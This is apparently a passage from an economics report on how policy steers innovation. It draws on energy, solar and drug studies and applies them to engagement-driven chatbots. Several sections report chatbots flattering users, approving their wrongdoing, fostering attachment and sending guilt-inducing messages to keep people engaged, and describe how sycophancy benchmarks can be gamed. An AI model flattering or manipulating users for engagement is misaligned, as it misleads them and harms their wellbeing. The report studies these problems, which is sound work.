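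People may also use a platform mainly because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram while other students stayed. They then asked how the students would value a plan for everyone to leave together. Many students wanted to be paid to leave alone, but would themselves pay for everyone, including them, to leave. Their use of the platform makes it look valuable, although they would rather it did not exist.

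This result complicates Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate of what Facebook is worth to its users. Part of the payment people wanted for giving it up may be compensation for missing what their friends are doing there. This may be less of a problem when estimating what AI companions are worth, because their value depends less on whether friends use them.

Ranking by engagement can also give people content they don't want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more hostility toward political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, hostility fell, but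 users might have seen more posts that matched their existing views.

Removing algorithmic ranking from a feed does not necessarily change what people believe. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) describes a trial that Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. They gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes, knowledge and polarisation did not change measurably.

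A policy that reduced time on Facebook could therefore succeed by one measure and fail by another. The trial may also miss effects that would appear only if everyone switched, because participants' friends, news outlets and politicians still posted for an audience that mostly used the algorithm.

### When a proxy becomes the target

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something harder to measure. Return visits may be a reasonable proxy for benefit until a company starts training its product to increase them.

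Suppose users reward both usefulness and flattery, so a chatbot's reply scores one point for each unit of either. If usefulness ranges from 1 to 10 and flattery only from 0 to 1, a high score nearly always means a useful reply. Training on the score can change this if flattery is easier to increase than usefulness. It would then favour a reply with 5 units of usefulness and 8 of flattery, which scores 13, over one with 10 units of usefulness and 1 of flattery, which scores 11.

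The HH update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 fits this pattern, since its training had rewarded users' approval. OpenAI later said that its offline tests and A/B test had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the test results over its expert testers, although those results measured much the same user approval that had helped cause the problem.

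A short-term proxy can also mislead when users answer honestly. Companies usually train models on people's preferences in single conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people did find warmer chatbots more engaging at first, but a month later the appeal was much weaker than their first conversation had suggested.

Proxies influence what companies develop as well as what they release. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether chatbot users will return within six hours and uses the predictions to choose which new versions should receive a live trial. The paper warns that the proxy does not measure welfare and could screen out a version that would have helped users. No live trial would then reveal that version's benefits.

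Measures of harm can be poor proxies too. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) surveyed young adults about their chatbot use and found that existing scales for AI dependence did not match participants' own reports of dependence. Dependent and non-dependent users differed in how often they used chatbots and in how their use had changed over time, but not significantly in session length. A reminder that appears only after a long session could therefore miss someone who uses a chatbot for two minutes at a time, 50 times a day.

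### Tests of manipulative conduct

Benchmarks are a quicker way to assess a chatbot than studies of its users, because they examine only its replies. DarkBench, which *AI Watchdog* cites, tests language models for manipulative patterns, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging users to see the chatbot as a friend. EUDAIMONIA, which Huang and colleagues ran on 26 models, includes checks for engagement hooks.

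Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy with the action endorsement rate. Among replies that explicitly approve or disapprove of a user's action, this is the share that approve. Across 11 models, AI approved 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

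A company could improve these scores without making its model more honest. A model that approved of 10 actions, disapproved of 10 and avoided taking a position on 80 would have an endorsement rate of 50%. If it disapproved of those 80 as well, its rate would fall to 10%, whether or not the criticism was fair. On the Reddit posts, a model that condemned everyone would get a perfect score. A good test therefore needs both cases where the user is right and cases where the user is wrong.

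The farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues is easy to repeat on any app, but it has a similar weakness. A company could train its companion to say goodbye politely and still have it send a needy message the next morning.

Most benchmarks don't show how much a model with a bad score harms people. Kirk and colleagues linked scores to harm more directly. They used a language model to score 100 AI models on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, and found that the average rose by 0.95 points a year between 2023 and 2025. They then placed these models on the warmth scale from their trial, where 0 was the unaltered trial model and 0.5 was the level that produced the most attachment. The typical 2025 model was at 0.28. Regulators could use this method to estimate a new chatbot's likely effects from its score, though the estimate assumes that people would respond to it as they did to the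 older model in the trial.

### Feelings, welfare and willingness to pay

Benchmarks cannot replace studies of what happens to users, but the results of those studies depend on what researchers measure. Ratings given immediately after a conversation are easy to collect and capture real enjoyment. They also favour sycophantic and relationship-seeking chatbots, which did not improve users' health or social lives in the longer trials.

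Questionnaires on loneliness, depression or life satisfaction come closer to measuring welfare. The effects are often small, so the trials have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,570 people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.20 SD requires only about 390 per group. Trials can use fewer people if researchers survey them repeatedly and account for their starting scores, as Zhao and colleagues did.

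Such a trial is affordable for a widely used product. Paying 3,140 people $40 a week for four weeks would cost about $500,000. Running one for every update of every companion app would be impractical, especially since companies can release a new version before the trial of the last one ends. Benchmarks could identify the versions that most need a trial.

Willingness to pay measures benefits in money, which makes it convenient for setting a tax or subsidy. But people with self-control problems may demand a high payment to give up something they wish they used less. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would accept $40 a week to give up AI, so that figure is weak evidence of what AI is worth to the average user.

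People's behaviour after going without a product could be better evidence, since they have experienced life both with and without it. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial ended, people who had given up AI for 14 days reported using it much less than the other participants did. But usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no clear difference between the groups. Surveys alone could therefore mislead a government about whether people had changed their habits, and it would need access to companies' usage data to check.

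## Statistical studies of steering in energy

Economists have learned the most about how companies redirect their research by studying the energy industry, where fuel prices and government policies have changed many times and patents record what companies were working on.

### How researchers detect a change of direction

In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) sort inventions in electricity generation by the technical field codes that patent offices assign to applications. They classify sources such as solar, wind, hydro and nuclear power as clean, burning coal, oil and gas as dirty, and more efficient combustion and power from biomass or waste as "grey". Companies often seek protection for one invention in several countries, so the researchers count each group of related applications once. In some calculations, they give more weight to patents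 that later patents cite.

Researchers also need a change in profitability that the inventors did not cause. Comparing years of expensive gas with years of cheap gas can mislead, because better solar panels reduce demand for gas and may lower its price. Dugoua and Gerarden rely on a price drop that followed new drilling methods for shale deposits. Gas prices fell sharply in the United States and Canada in 2009, but because gas is difficult to ship overseas, they did not fall in the same way elsewhere for many years.

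This change affected companies to different degrees. As a simplified example, suppose a turbine maker does 70% of its business in Germany and 30% in the United States. If gas becomes 20% cheaper in the United States alone, the average gas price across this company's markets falls by about 6%, while the price for a rival that sells only in the United States falls by the full 20%. Researchers compare how patenting changes at the two companies, after allowing for events that affected every company that year. They usually report an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in patents associated with a 1% change in price.

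### Fuel prices and car patents

Early estimates of this elasticity were small. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that Popp (2002) estimated it at 0.06 in the short run and 0.35 in the long run. A 10% rise in energy prices would thus increase energy-saving innovation by 0.6% at first and about 3.5% eventually. Dugoua and Gerarden also cite Newell, Jaffe and Stavins's (1999) study of household appliances as evidence that higher energy prices encourage such innovation.

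More patents on energy saving could mean more research overall, rather than a shift in its direction. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues sorted car companies' patents from 80 countries into dirty ones, for the combustion engine, and clean ones, such as those for electric and hybrid cars. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones, as expected if research was redirected. Dugoua reports their elasticity for clean patents as 0.84 to 0.97, so a 10% higher fuel price would bring about 8% to 10% more clean patents.

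Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence. A company with many past patents on combustion engines tended to keep patenting them, and companies were influenced by earlier research around them as well as their own. Two carmakers can therefore respond differently to the same petrol price. Acemoglu's estimates for energy also come from these data.

The paper also simulates how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean car technology to overtake dirty technology. This is harder to estimate from the data, which show how carmakers respond to modest increases in fuel prices that might later reverse. They could respond differently to a large tax that they expect to last.

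### Banning a product: the Montreal Protocol

Governments can also redirect research by restricting a product. In 1987 high-income countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. It first required a 50% cut by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete ban. The agreement also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

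Dugoua tested the popular account that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because companies already had substitutes ready. She counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 substitute molecules, and compared them with mentions of other chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. The protocol increased patents on the substitutes by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, which weights the other chemicals to match the substitutes' trend before the protocol, gave increases of 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

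Patents rose gradually after governments signed, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, which they would have rushed to patent right away. Consumer pressure does not seem to explain the increase either, because patents rose about as much for molecules not used in consumer appliances. Chemists had known of the substitutes in theory for decades, but companies still had to study their toxicity and adapt them to thousands of existing machines and processes.

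Research moved so much because the agreement made CFCs much less attractive, not because inventors were unusually responsive. According to an earlier estimate, merely holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. For a price increase of that size, Dugoua's lower figure for patents implies an elasticity of only 0.14 to 0.27.

A milder rule a decade earlier had no such effect. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays by 1978, and manufacturers could comply cheaply by switching to devices such as pump sprays. The ban reduced pollution but gave companies little reason to do new research, and few patents on the 14 substitutes followed. A law against one manipulative chatbot feature could also reduce harm without encouraging new research if companies can comply by deleting the feature.

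Other policies, such as the European carbon market, fall between a fuel price and a ban. In a carbon market, companies need a permit for each tonne they emit, so the policy itself creates the price. Dugoua cites a study of the European market, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), as part of the evidence that environmental policies encourage cleaner technology.

### Solar power: paying the buyers

*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports that solar panels became 91% cheaper between 2004 and 2019. During those years some governments subsidised people who installed panels, and others subsidised the companies that made them.

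Germany supported buyers of solar systems through a feed-in tariff, which guarantees them a price for their electricity, usually well above what other generators receive. Japan introduced one after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and the United States offered a tax credit worth 30% of the investment. These policies clearly increased sales of solar panels, and *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) examines whether they also made the panels better.

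Gerarden used data from 2010 to 2015 on 15 manufacturers that together made about 70% of conventional solar panels. He measured progress by energy conversion efficiency, the share of incoming sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. Anyone can verify this figure, and a more efficient panel needs less material for the same power. He estimated how subsidies affected sales, inferred each company's costs from its market share, and then calculated how often companies would invest in higher efficiency if they expected to sell less. In his model, each improvement cost about $109 million, with a wide margin of error.

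For every 100 watts of solar panels sold in those years, Gerarden's model predicts that companies would have sold 49 watts without subsidies if the technology had improved just as fast. When companies in the model can respond to the smaller market by innovating less, the prediction falls to 22 watts.

The drop from 49 to 22 depends heavily on Gerarden's assumption that subsidies affected all the other sources of lower production costs in the same proportion as efficiency. Better efficiency explains only 3% to 32% of the fall in those costs, and he calls the resulting estimate "somewhat speculative". Under that assumption, counting innovation more than doubles the estimated economic benefits of the subsidies, but it adds just 4% if they affected efficiency alone. The study is therefore much better evidence that subsidies increased sales than that they caused most of the fall in costs.

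It also shows that a subsidy's benefits can spread to other countries. German subsidies encouraged manufacturers around the world to innovate, which made panels cheaper and increased installations. In the model, 86% of the extra installations from this innovation were outside Germany.

### Solar power: paying the makers

Many of those manufacturers were in China. IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* explains that the industry first grew as an exporter with help from local governments. When European countries withdrew subsidies after the financial crisis, China's central government created a domestic market to save the industry.

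Local support makes the Chinese case easier to study because cities began subsidizing solar at different times and many never did. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues read every solar regulation in a national legal database and found 78 city subsidies that specified an amount of money. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted at least one. The researchers compared each group of adopting cities with a weighted average of cities that never adopted one, with weights chosen so that both had followed similar trends before the subsidies began.

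After a city introduced a subsidy, patents by its solar companies rose by about 64%, from roughly 13 to 21 a year in an average city. Chinese patents can be easy to obtain, but the result was similar when the researchers weighted patents by later citations. The effect on patents outside solar technology was about half as large and not statistically significant, so the extra research was mainly in solar technology, as the cities intended.

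The effect on patenting depended on the type of subsidy. Subsidies for production raised patenting by about 140%, and packages that also rewarded innovation raised it by about 190%. Many of the new patents described better ways of manufacturing, which suggests that companies learned by producing more. Subsidies for installing panels reduced air pollution but had no clear effect on local patenting. They may still have encouraged research elsewhere, since a household in Beijing can buy panels from a factory in another province. A comparison between cities would miss that research, much as a study of Germany alone would have missed most of what German subsidies achieved.

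In slides from July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that patenting also rose in cities next to those that introduced subsidies, probably because knowledge spread. This is the opposite of what we would expect if subsidised cities gained only by luring companies from their neighbours. The researchers also acknowledge "mild pre-trends for some outcomes", meaning that some subsidised cities were already on a different path before the policy. The weighting is meant to correct for this, but officials may still have backed solar where they expected it to grow.

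To estimate the subsidies' effect on the whole country, the researchers modelled how companies decide whether to enter the industry, how much to make and whether to innovate. In the model, the subsidies account for about half of the fall in solar prices and 45% of the growth in innovation. Each dollar of subsidy produced $1.65 in benefits for Chinese citizens, and about twice that when climate benefits were included. Innovation subsidies gave the best value for money. That ranking comes from the model alone, since no city subsidised innovation without also subsidising production.

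The data also don't show whether temporary support would have been enough to keep the industry innovating. The effect on patents lasted at least 13 years, but most of the cities still had their policies at the end of the period, and the researchers often couldn't tell when a policy stopped.

The credit for cheaper panels cannot be divided neatly between countries. In Gerarden's preferred scenario, subsidies for buyers account for two thirds of the fall in prices between 2010 and 2015. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues attribute half of the fall over a longer period to Chinese local governments. These shares add up to more than the whole, partly because the periods differ and partly because each policy made the other more effective. Foreign subsidies for buyers created demand that let Chinese factories expand, and Chinese cities' subsidies for manufacturers lowered prices, so the foreign subsidies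 bought more panels.

ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), from an American technology-policy think tank, argues that subsidised Chinese production undermined promising alternatives to the dominant type of solar panel. If so, policy moved research from fossil fuels to solar power but also narrowed the range of solar research. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues say in a March 2026 summary that the effect on solar industries outside China "remains an open question". They also doubt that every industry would respond as well as solar did, because solar was a young industry whose firms had more left to learn than those in a mature industry such as shipbuilding.

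Trade policy has worked less well. *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers avoided American tariffs by moving production to countries the tariffs did not cover. Panel prices rose in the United States relative to other markets. Domestic manufacturers and the government gained a little, but buyers and the environment lost more. Employment and wages in the American solar industry fell.

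### Cheap gas and the withdrawal of American support

Research can also move in the wrong direction without anyone intending it. American shale gas production grew more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018. Gas emits much less carbon than coal, so many people saw it as a bridge to cleaner energy. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024) model the American electricity sector in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* and estimate that the boom did reduce the sector's emissions by about 4.5% in the short run.

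Cheap gas also competed with wind and solar power, which made improving them less rewarding. Renewable energy's share of American patent applications fell from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. American inventors filed 2,955 green patents in 2009 and 860 in 2016.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared gas prices with energy patents in up to 32 countries between 1978 and 2016. When gas became 1% more expensive in a country than elsewhere, the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents by that country's inventors was about 0.25% higher two years later. They treat this as a correlation because something else could have affected both gas prices and patents.

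An elasticity of 0.25 also seems too small to explain the whole collapse. At that elasticity, the ratio would have fallen by only about 16% even if the price of gas had halved. The estimate excludes changes that affected every country at once, so the true response may be stronger, but other causes probably contributed. Competition from Chinese solar panels is an obvious candidate, although American wind patents fell in the same way. Inventors may also have used up the easier ideas. Public research spending showed no similar reversal.

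The long-run results come from a model in which scientists choose between fossil and green technology. If American policy had stayed as it was between 2006 and 2020, the boom would have pushed the country into a "fossil-fuel trap", where green technology never catches up. The Inflation Reduction Act, which greatly increased American support for clean energy, would avoid the trap if it lasted, though the boom would still hold back renewable research for decades. In either case, emissions are about 30% to 35% higher by 2100 than they would be without the boom. The welfare loss is equivalent to 1.5% of yearly consumption under the old policies and about 0.4% if the act is permanent.

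In July 2025 Congress passed a law that ends many of the act's clean-energy tax credits early. Some support remains, so the United States now lies somewhere between the two scenarios. Judging by the model, renewable research will probably fall further behind than it would have if the act had stayed intact. It is too early to check this prediction with patents, because inventors need time to respond and recent patent records are incomplete. They are so incomplete that Acemoglu and colleagues ended their series eight years before they published. The reversal also gives companies reason to trust the next promise of support less, since research that begins today may become profitable only after another change of government.

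### Who does the new research

Dugoua and Gerarden followed individual inventors to see whether researchers change fields when the rewards change. Of the energy inventors active in a typical year, 30% had recently patented only in clean energy, 60% only in grey or dirty energy, and 10% in both.

They then estimated that clean patents would rise by 26% if gas became 54% more expensive for ten years, which is roughly what a carbon price of $51 a tonne would do. The table compares the sources of these additional patents with the sources of all clean patents.

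| Inventor's earlier patents | Share of all clean patents | Share of additional clean patents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | 46% | 71% |
| None | 32% | 23% |
| Outside energy | 19% | About −1%, too imprecise to tell from zero |
| Grey or dirty energy only | 4% | 7% |

Most of the response comes from people who already worked on clean energy and produced more, and very little comes from fossil fuel specialists switching to clean energy. This fits the carmakers' results if companies redirect research by moving money from one team to another, without asking engine designers to become battery chemists.

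A subsidy may have less effect if few people can do the work it funds. Dugoua and Gerarden conclude that governments should also help increase the number of inventors working on clean energy. Their method can't show how well that would work, because an inventor appears in the data only after filing a patent. A student who chose solar physics because of high gas prices might not appear for a decade.

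AI engineers can probably change fields more easily than energy inventors. Someone who trains a companion chatbot to remember conversations has most of the skills needed to do the same for an AI tutor. But people who can measure whether a student has learned or a patient has improved may be as scarce as solar specialists were. If so, extra money for beneficial products would raise their pay before it produced much new research.

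### From carbon to engagement

A tonne of carbon dioxide adds the same amount to the atmosphere wherever it is emitted, and governments can calculate emissions from the fuel that companies burn. Economists disagree about the cost of the damage. Dugoua and Gerarden used $51 a tonne, while Acemoglu's calculations for energy started from $185. But they agree on what they are pricing, so a government can pick a figure, announce it and revise it later.

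Harm from engagement has no such unit. If a government taxed chatbots at one cent a minute, a company would pay 40 cents when a student spent 40 minutes learning algebra, but only 2 cents when a companion chatbot made a lonely user feel guilty enough to stay two more minutes. Counting messages or return visits would have the same problem. Loss of wellbeing per user might be a better unit, but trials can detect it only with large groups, and it may differ between a teenager and a retired adult.

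The lack of a measure of harm weakens one of the main arguments for steering. Acemoglu concentrates on externalities and markups because researchers can in principle measure them, and a government that corrects a measured distortion can set a price and let companies find the best alternative rather than "pick winners". Without a measure, officials have to decide for themselves which products deserve support, the kind of judgement that critics of industrial policy trust least.

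Substitution also differs between energy and chatbots. Solar electricity runs a refrigerator as well as electricity from gas, at least while the sun shines, so buyers will switch if the price is right. Chatbot users may prefer the harmful version, as people did when Cheng and colleagues offered them flattery. A company that gave up engagement hooks alone could lose customers to one that kept them. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by binding all competitors at once and restricting specific chemicals. A rule against specific, testable kinds of chatbot conduct would be closer to that model than to a carbon tax, but companies could also satisfy it more easily with a simple substitute, as aerosol makers did with pump sprays.

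Shale gas suggests a further risk. An AI companion that flatters less but is still designed to hold attention might reduce harm now, as gas did when it replaced coal. But if it became very profitable, it could draw engineers and investment away from products that do not depend on attention. Policymakers who rewarded only the milder companion might then need to support those alternatives separately.

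Researchers would also struggle to repeat the energy studies for AI. Gas prices differ between countries because gas is hard to transport, whereas companies can offer the same chatbot almost everywhere. Laws that start at different times in different places could provide a comparison, as the Chinese city subsidies did, but solar companies had factories in particular cities. An AI company that sells nationwide may respond to one state's law by changing its research for every customer, which would leave no unaffected group to compare. Researchers would also need a measure of effort other than patents, such as job advertisements or the number of staff on each product.

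## Statistical studies of steering in pharmaceuticals

Drug companies choose which diseases to work on, and each disease is nearly a separate market, because an asthma inhaler is no use for treating gout. These markets also grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to science, such as when a population ages or a government extends insurance. This makes it easier for economists to test whether research follows expected profit in pharmaceuticals than in chatbots, which often serve several purposes at once.

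Gout is an example. The number of American cases may have doubled in three decades as the population grew older and heavier. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) cites Ardea Biosciences, a small company that discovered by accident that an AIDS drug it was developing might work against gout. The company shifted its focus to gout and hoped for sales of $1 billion a year.

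### Market size and new drugs

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the baby boomers, the large generation born after the Second World War, to look for this kind of shift across the industry. They sorted American prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey from the 1990s to estimate the share of income each age group spent on each. They held these shares fixed, so that a category's "potential market" grew only when the age groups that used it gained people or income.

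Suppose people in their fifties spend 1% of their income on a category of drugs and people in their twenties spend 0.1%. If each group earns $100 billion, the potential market is $1.1 billion. If the older group's income then rises to $120 billion and the younger group's falls to $80 billion, the potential market grows by about 16%, even though each group still spends the same share of its income and the drugs have not improved.

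Between 1970 and 2000, a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. The response was similar for drugs whose active ingredient was new to the United States. Approvals of these drugs seemed to be most closely related to market size five years later, so companies may have planned for an ageing population.

Comparing drug categories shows which drugs companies develop, but the total number of drugs may respond quite differently to market size. When Acemoglu and Linn removed their controls for events that affected every category at once, a 1% larger market was associated with only about 0.2% more drugs. Other changes over the period probably explain part of the difference between this estimate and the one with controls.

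The 4% figure is also fragile. It gives more weight to categories with higher spending. Without the weights it falls to 1.8%, which is too imprecise to rule out zero effect, and leaving out antibiotics has much the same result. The estimate for drugs with new ingredients holds up without the weights, but it too becomes imprecise without antibiotics.

Dubois and colleagues found a much smaller response. They counted drugs with new active ingredients sold in any of 14 countries and used sales from 1997 to 2007 to estimate what each class of drug would earn over its lifetime. Because a good drug can enlarge its own market, they relied on differences in revenue that could be predicted from population, deaths from disease and national income. In their preferred estimate, 1% more revenue leads to 0.23% more new drugs, though other methods gave figures from 0.03% to 0.32%.

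At 0.23%, companies need about $2.5 billion of additional lifetime revenue to develop one more drug. That is plausible because developing a drug cost an estimated $800 million to $1 billion at the time, and production and marketing used up about half of revenue, so a drug had to earn $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how the researchers define a market. In a separate survey of doctors, Acemoglu and Linn found that when a category's potential market grew by 1%, actual use of its drugs grew by about 4%. The number of new drugs therefore grew roughly in line with actual use. Measuring the market by actual use reduces the gap from about seventeenfold to about fourfold, though this conversion is rough, partly because better drugs may have caused some of the extra use.

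Competition and rising costs may explain more of it. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, each new drug takes the whole market from the one before. Dubois and colleagues point out that drugs usually share a market, because patients respond to them differently. In the simplest version of their model, four times as many patients support only twice as many drugs, because competition lowers prices. Total revenue also doubles, so the number of drugs still rises in proportion to revenue. The number rises more slowly than revenue only if each new drug costs more to develop as the market grows, perhaps because companies have already used the easier ideas.

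Studies of clinical trials tend to find larger responses to market size than studies of finished drugs. In 2006 Medicare, the American public insurance for elderly and disabled people, began to subsidise prescription drugs through Part D. Blume-Kohout and Sood (2013) compared drug classes that Medicare patients used heavily with those they used little. Dubois and colleagues report that the study found a 1% larger market led to 2.8% more early-stage trials. Many trials fail, and the extra ones may fail more often, so the number of useful drugs could grow much less than the number of trials.

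The insurance's design also affected the response. A passage from the study, quoted by the health policy blog Healthcare Economist, reports stronger effects in "protected classes", where Medicare requires insurers to cover nearly every drug. A company could be more confident of sales in these classes than in those where insurers could refuse to pay.

These differences affect forecasts of what happens when governments pay less for drugs. Medicare, for example, now negotiates some drug prices. If lower prices cut expected revenue in a drug class by 10%, the estimate from Dubois and colleagues implies about 2% fewer new drugs in that class, while a proportional response would mean 10% fewer. The Part D estimate implies that early-stage trials would fall by about a quarter. Companies could also shift research toward drugs whose prices they expected Medicare not to negotiate, and an industry-wide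 average would not show that shift.

### Vaccine policies and the research they attracted

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studies three American policies intended to increase vaccination rather than encourage research. In 1986 the government set up a fund to compensate people injured by certain childhood vaccines, which protected manufacturers from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. In 1993 Medicare began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. The table shows the average number of new clinical trials companies started each year before and after these policies.

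| Vaccine | Policy | 1983–86 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | Recommendation for infants | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Flu | Medicare coverage | 0 | 3 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | Compensation fund | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Whooping cough | Compensation fund | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Polio | Compensation fund | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Compensation fund | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of 26 other diseases | None | 0.09 | 0.6 |

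Vaccine research was growing anyway, as the last row shows. After allowing for this, Finkelstein estimated that the policies added about 1.2 trials a year for each affected vaccine. Trials began to increase about a year after a policy started. Once a policy had been in place for at least seven years, regulators also approved more vaccines.

Companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research for every extra dollar of annual revenue they could expect. A government that created a market worth $100 million a year could therefore expect about $6 million of additional research each year. This would be an expensive way to pay for research if people did not also receive the vaccines.

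Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal trials or patents, which come earlier in vaccine development. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (2005), a critique of plans for advance purchase commitments, interprets her results as evidence that large companies tested vaccines they had already shelved. It gives the example of a malaria vaccine that GlaxoSmithKline had shelved for 15 years, until push funding paid for trials.

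The evidence for this interpretation is mixed. The records of animal trials were poor, and researchers patent relatively little basic vaccine research, so Finkelstein could have missed an increase in either. The extra clinical trials also continued until her data ended in 1999. If companies had only been testing a stock of old vaccines, they should eventually have run out. But well over half of the extra trials tested combinations of vaccines, which usually require less new technology than a new vaccine against a single disease.

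The policies increased research on the chosen diseases without a fall in trials for other diseases. Finkelstein thinks this is because large drug companies can raise money for more trials without cancelling others. Acemoglu's model rules out such an increase in total research because it assumes a fixed number of scientists.

More research also did not always mean more benefit. Finkelstein estimated that for most of the diseases, the new vaccines mainly took customers from existing ones, so the research money was wasted, although the amounts were small. In one case, however, better vaccines brought more benefit than getting more people to take the old one.

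### Orphan drugs and the problem of definitions

The policies in Finkelstein's study increased what a vaccine could earn. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 instead reduced the cost of research on rare diseases. American regulators had approved only 36 drugs for these diseases by 1982. The act gave companies a tax credit for half their spending on clinical trials and seven years of protection from competitors selling the same drug for the same disease. At first, companies had to prove that a drug would be unprofitable, and few applied. In 1984 Congress replaced this test with a limit of 200,000 American patients per disease.

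A draft paper, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (Yin, 2006), estimated that the Orphan Drug Act increased new trials for recognised rare diseases by 68%. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) found a lasting increase only for the more common rare diseases. For the rarest, trials rose briefly after the act passed, probably because companies tested drugs they had already discovered but set aside as unprofitable.

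Suppose trials of a drug cost $100 million, or $50 million after the tax credit. A drug that would earn $70 million before trial costs is now worth developing, but one that would earn $30 million still isn't. The credit doesn't increase what the second drug earns, so making it worth developing would require a larger credit or a promise to buy the drug.

The patient limit also gave companies a reason to define diseases more narrowly. A company with a drug for a disease that affects 250,000 people could not claim the credit. But if it sought approval only for a severe form that affects 150,000, it could claim the credit and then sell the drug to many of the others, since doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that regulators haven't approved. Yin calls this "balkanization". Dividing a disease can also be medically justified if a drug works especially well for one group of patients.

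To distinguish the two, Yin looked at which diseases companies subdivided. They seldom subdivided diseases that were already rare, but often subdivided those with slightly more than 200,000 patients. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than one would expect from the official number of patients. Both findings suggest that companies divided diseases to get the credit.

In the draft, Yin classed about a quarter of the trials that the act generated as balkanization. The published version, *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin 2009), attributed half of the total response to subdivided diseases, but estimated that only 10% of that work, or about 5% of the total response, would have happened without the act. *The US Orphan Drug Act*, a review of how companies have used the law, reports that at least 9% of the 352 approved orphan drugs became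 blockbusters, and that companies revived at least 14 discontinued products as orphan drugs.

Relabelling would be easier with software than with drugs, because a drug company has to run a trial on the group of patients it names, while an AI company might only have to rewrite an app store description. If a government gave a tax credit for educational chatbots, for example, the maker of a companion chatbot could add a vocabulary quiz and apply for the credit.

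### Patents and treatments that take years to test

Drug companies usually apply for a patent before they begin clinical trials, and the patent lasts 20 years from the application, so each additional year of testing leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition. A drug that reaches the market 8 years after the application has 12 years of protected sales, while one that takes 17 years has only 3.

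*Do firms underinvest in long-term research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examined how this affects cancer research. A trial has to continue until researchers can tell whether the drug helps patients live longer. This takes less time for late-stage cancer, because patients without an effective treatment may survive only for months. A trial of an early-stage treatment may take many years, and a trial of a preventive drug even longer.

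Budish and colleagues found several signs that private research favours shorter projects. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* reports that drugs for late-stage cancer are also cheaper to develop, partly because their trials are shorter. Acemoglu found that higher markups push research toward curative medicine too, so the two effects may reinforce each other. One of his examples is Yervoy, a melanoma drug approved in 2011 that extended life by about four months and cost $120,000 for four doses. Researchers can detect a four-month gain much sooner than they can show that a drug prevents melanoma.

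Patents may not be the only cause. Companies might also be too impatient, valuing distant profits less than society should, and Budish and colleagues include both explanations in their model. The remedy depends on which matters more. Starting patents when sales begin would protect slow projects as much as fast ones, but an impatient company might still avoid the slow ones. A research subsidy for long projects could help in either case.

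They also consider letting companies use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival. Doctors can measure whether a tumour has shrunk long before they know whether the patient will live longer, so the trial is shorter and more of the patent term remains when the drug goes on sale. But a drug can shrink tumours without extending life, so a poor surrogate would attract research into drugs that do well on the measurement but do little for patients.

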